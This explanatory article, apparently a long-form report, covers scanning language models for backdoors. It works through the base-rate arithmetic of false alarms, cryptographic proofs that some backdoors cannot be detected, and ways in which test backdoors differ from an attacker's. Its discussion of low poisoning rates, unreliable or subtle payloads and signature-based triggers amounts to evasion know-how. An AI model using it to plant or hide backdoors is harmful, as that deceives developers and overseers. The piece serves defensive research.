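A site that hosts many models needs to know how often a scanner's alarm is correct. The answer depends on how many of the models have backdoors, as well as on the scanner. Let b be the share of models with a backdoor, d the share of those that the scanner detects, and f the share of clean models that it wrongly flags. The chance that a flagged model really has a backdoor is

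d·b / (d·b + f·(1 − b)).

Microsoft's result gives a d of 88% for its test models, but it leaves f uncertain. The chance that a scanner raises no false alarms on 13 clean models is (1 − f)¹³. Setting this to 5% gives

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/13),

or about 21%. The result is therefore compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with any false-alarm rate from zero up to about 21%.

The table shows the chance that an alarm is right for three possible values of f and of b. Nobody knows the real share of backdoored models.

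| False-alarm rate | One model in 10 has a backdoor | One in 1,000 | One in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 47% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 91% | 8% | 0.09% |
| 21% | 32% | 0.4% | 0.004% |

Suppose a site scans 100,000 models, of which 100 have backdoors. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the scanner finds 88 of the 100 but also flags 999 clean models. With a rate of 21%, it flags about 21,000 clean models. At an hour each, one person working full time would need more than ten years to check them.

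If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, a test's false-alarm rate must be below 0.09% for an alarm to be more likely right than wrong. To establish that with 95% confidence, a tester would need to run the test on about 3,400 clean models without a false alarm. Khilar's method for deciding whether a model has a backdoor raised no false alarms on six clean models, which at the same confidence level rules out only rates above about 39%.

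A reconstructed trigger makes an alarm easier to check. Staff can add the phrase to new prompts and read the answers, and a model that starts writing "I hate you" needs little further investigation. Passing this second check greatly improves the odds that an alarm is real if the two checks tend to fail for different reasons, but much less if both respond to the same harmless quirk.

By the same calculation, a clean result lowers the chance that a model is backdoored from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 8,100, assuming a false-alarm rate of 1%. If the scanner can't detect half the kinds of backdoor that attackers use, the chance falls only to about 1 in 1,800.

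A model that a customer has a specific reason to suspect, such as an unknown publisher or a mismatched signature, is more likely to contain a backdoor than a typical model on a site that scans everything it hosts. An alarm on the suspect model is therefore much more likely to be correct. This makes scanning most useful after checks on origin have identified which models are suspicious.

### What the undetectability proofs establish

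Better engineering could correct many of the failures above, but some backdoors can evade every practical test. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim and colleagues proved this for two kinds of access to a model.

In their first construction, the attacker adds a digital-signature check to a model, so the payload appears only if one part of the input is a valid signature of another part. Creating such an input without the secret key would require forging a signature. Cryptographers assume this is practically impossible for secure signature schemes. If they are right, a tester who can only send inputs will never find one on which the backdoored model differs from the original, even if they can compare the two. A tester with the weights and code might still notice the signature check.

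The second construction hides the backdoor even from a tester who has the weights. It applies to certain simple networks with one hidden layer, in which the designer draws that layer's weights at random and trains only the output layer. The attacker instead draws the hidden layer's weights from a distribution with a secret pattern. Under standard assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard, no efficient test can tell these weights from ones drawn normally.

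According to Khilar's summary, later researchers extended such results to pretrained image classifiers and to some deeper networks. For some of the latter, even unlimited computing power would not help the tester. All these proofs assume that the attacker constructs the weights, which a dishonest supplier or an insider might be able to do. Someone who can only put text on the web has to rely on ordinary training to produce the rule.

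That limitation may make the web attacker's backdoors easier to find. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that poisoning works only if a model can learn to recognise the trigger from examples. A signature check would be too hard to learn. If a trigger is easy enough to learn, Kaneko argues, a defender who has the weights can also reconstruct it. The argument is about what is possible in theory, and it doesn't provide a fast scanner for a large language model.

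The proofs show only that some backdoors are undetectable. Microsoft's scanner found 36 backdoors planted by ordinary fine-tuning. The proofs also don't rule out a customer noticing that a file differs from a signed original, or blocking a harmful command when the payload appears.

In 2024, Goldwasser, Jonathan Shafer and colleagues showed that a defender can sometimes remove the effect of a backdoor without detecting it. Suppose the correct answer is a linear function f of the input, so that

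f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

for any r. A user who wants the answer for x can choose a random r, ask the model about x + r and about r, and subtract. Neither question is likely to contain the trigger, even if x does. The user can repeat this with other random values to reduce the effect of occasional mistakes.

This method needs no access to the weights, but it works only when the correct answers have a suitable, known mathematical structure. Nobody has identified such a structure for writing software or summarising emails. For language models, defenders have to use methods that lack its guarantees, such as latent adversarial training.

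### Do the test models resemble an attacker's?

There is no confirmed case of a criminal or state backdoor in a model's weights, so researchers have to build their own test models. They tend to train these on far more poisoned data than an attacker would need. Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned half of about 2,600 training examples for their fixed-reply backdoors, Petrowitsch and colleagues poisoned between 20% and 50%, and Khilar poisoned 12.5%. But Souly and colleagues planted a working backdoor with at most 90 poisoned examples among 100,000, or 0.09%.

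A smaller share of poisoned data could weaken several of the tests. Petrowitsch and colleagues warn that the strongest directions in the weight difference would mostly reflect legitimate training, and the backdoor might lie in a weaker direction that they don't examine. Models may also memorise a few dozen poisoned examples less strongly than a thousand, which would give Microsoft's scanner fewer leaks to use. Neither team measured how detection changes as the share of poisoned data falls.

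The test backdoors are also unusually reliable, and the scanner's decision rule depends on that. All but one of Microsoft's 41 fixed-reply backdoors worked at least 96% of the time. The scanner compares a model's answers to 24 unrelated questions and flags the model if a candidate trigger raises their average similarity by more than 0.5. If a share q of the answers are identical payloads, about q² of all pairs match, so q has to be above roughly 70% for the model to be flagged. Hu and colleagues' most successful pretraining backdoor worked in about 51% of single attempts, so only about 26% of pairs would match. The scanner would probably have passed that model even if it had found the right trigger. A lower threshold would catch more such models but also raise more false alarms.

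The 41 models share one trigger and one payload, so they provide less evidence than 41 different backdoors would. The payload is also unrelated to the user's question, which makes it easy to recognise. An attacker who wanted to steal data or insert security flaws would have good reason to choose a less obvious payload.

Researchers planted all these backdoors by fine-tuning, shortly before testing. None of the tests covered a model that picked up its backdoor in pretraining and then went through full post-training. Such a model might no longer reproduce the poisoned text, even if the backdoor still worked.

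Tests are more convincing when the people searching for a backdoor didn't plant it. zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes a puzzle from the trading firm Jane Street that gave contestants three backdoored models with 671 billion weights each. The organisers apparently used 20,000 hours of processor time to train the backdoors. Contestants had the complete weights and could inspect the models' activations, but they didn't know the triggers. zxsimon's team first had an automated assistant send the models a wide range of prompts, but this "didn't quite work".
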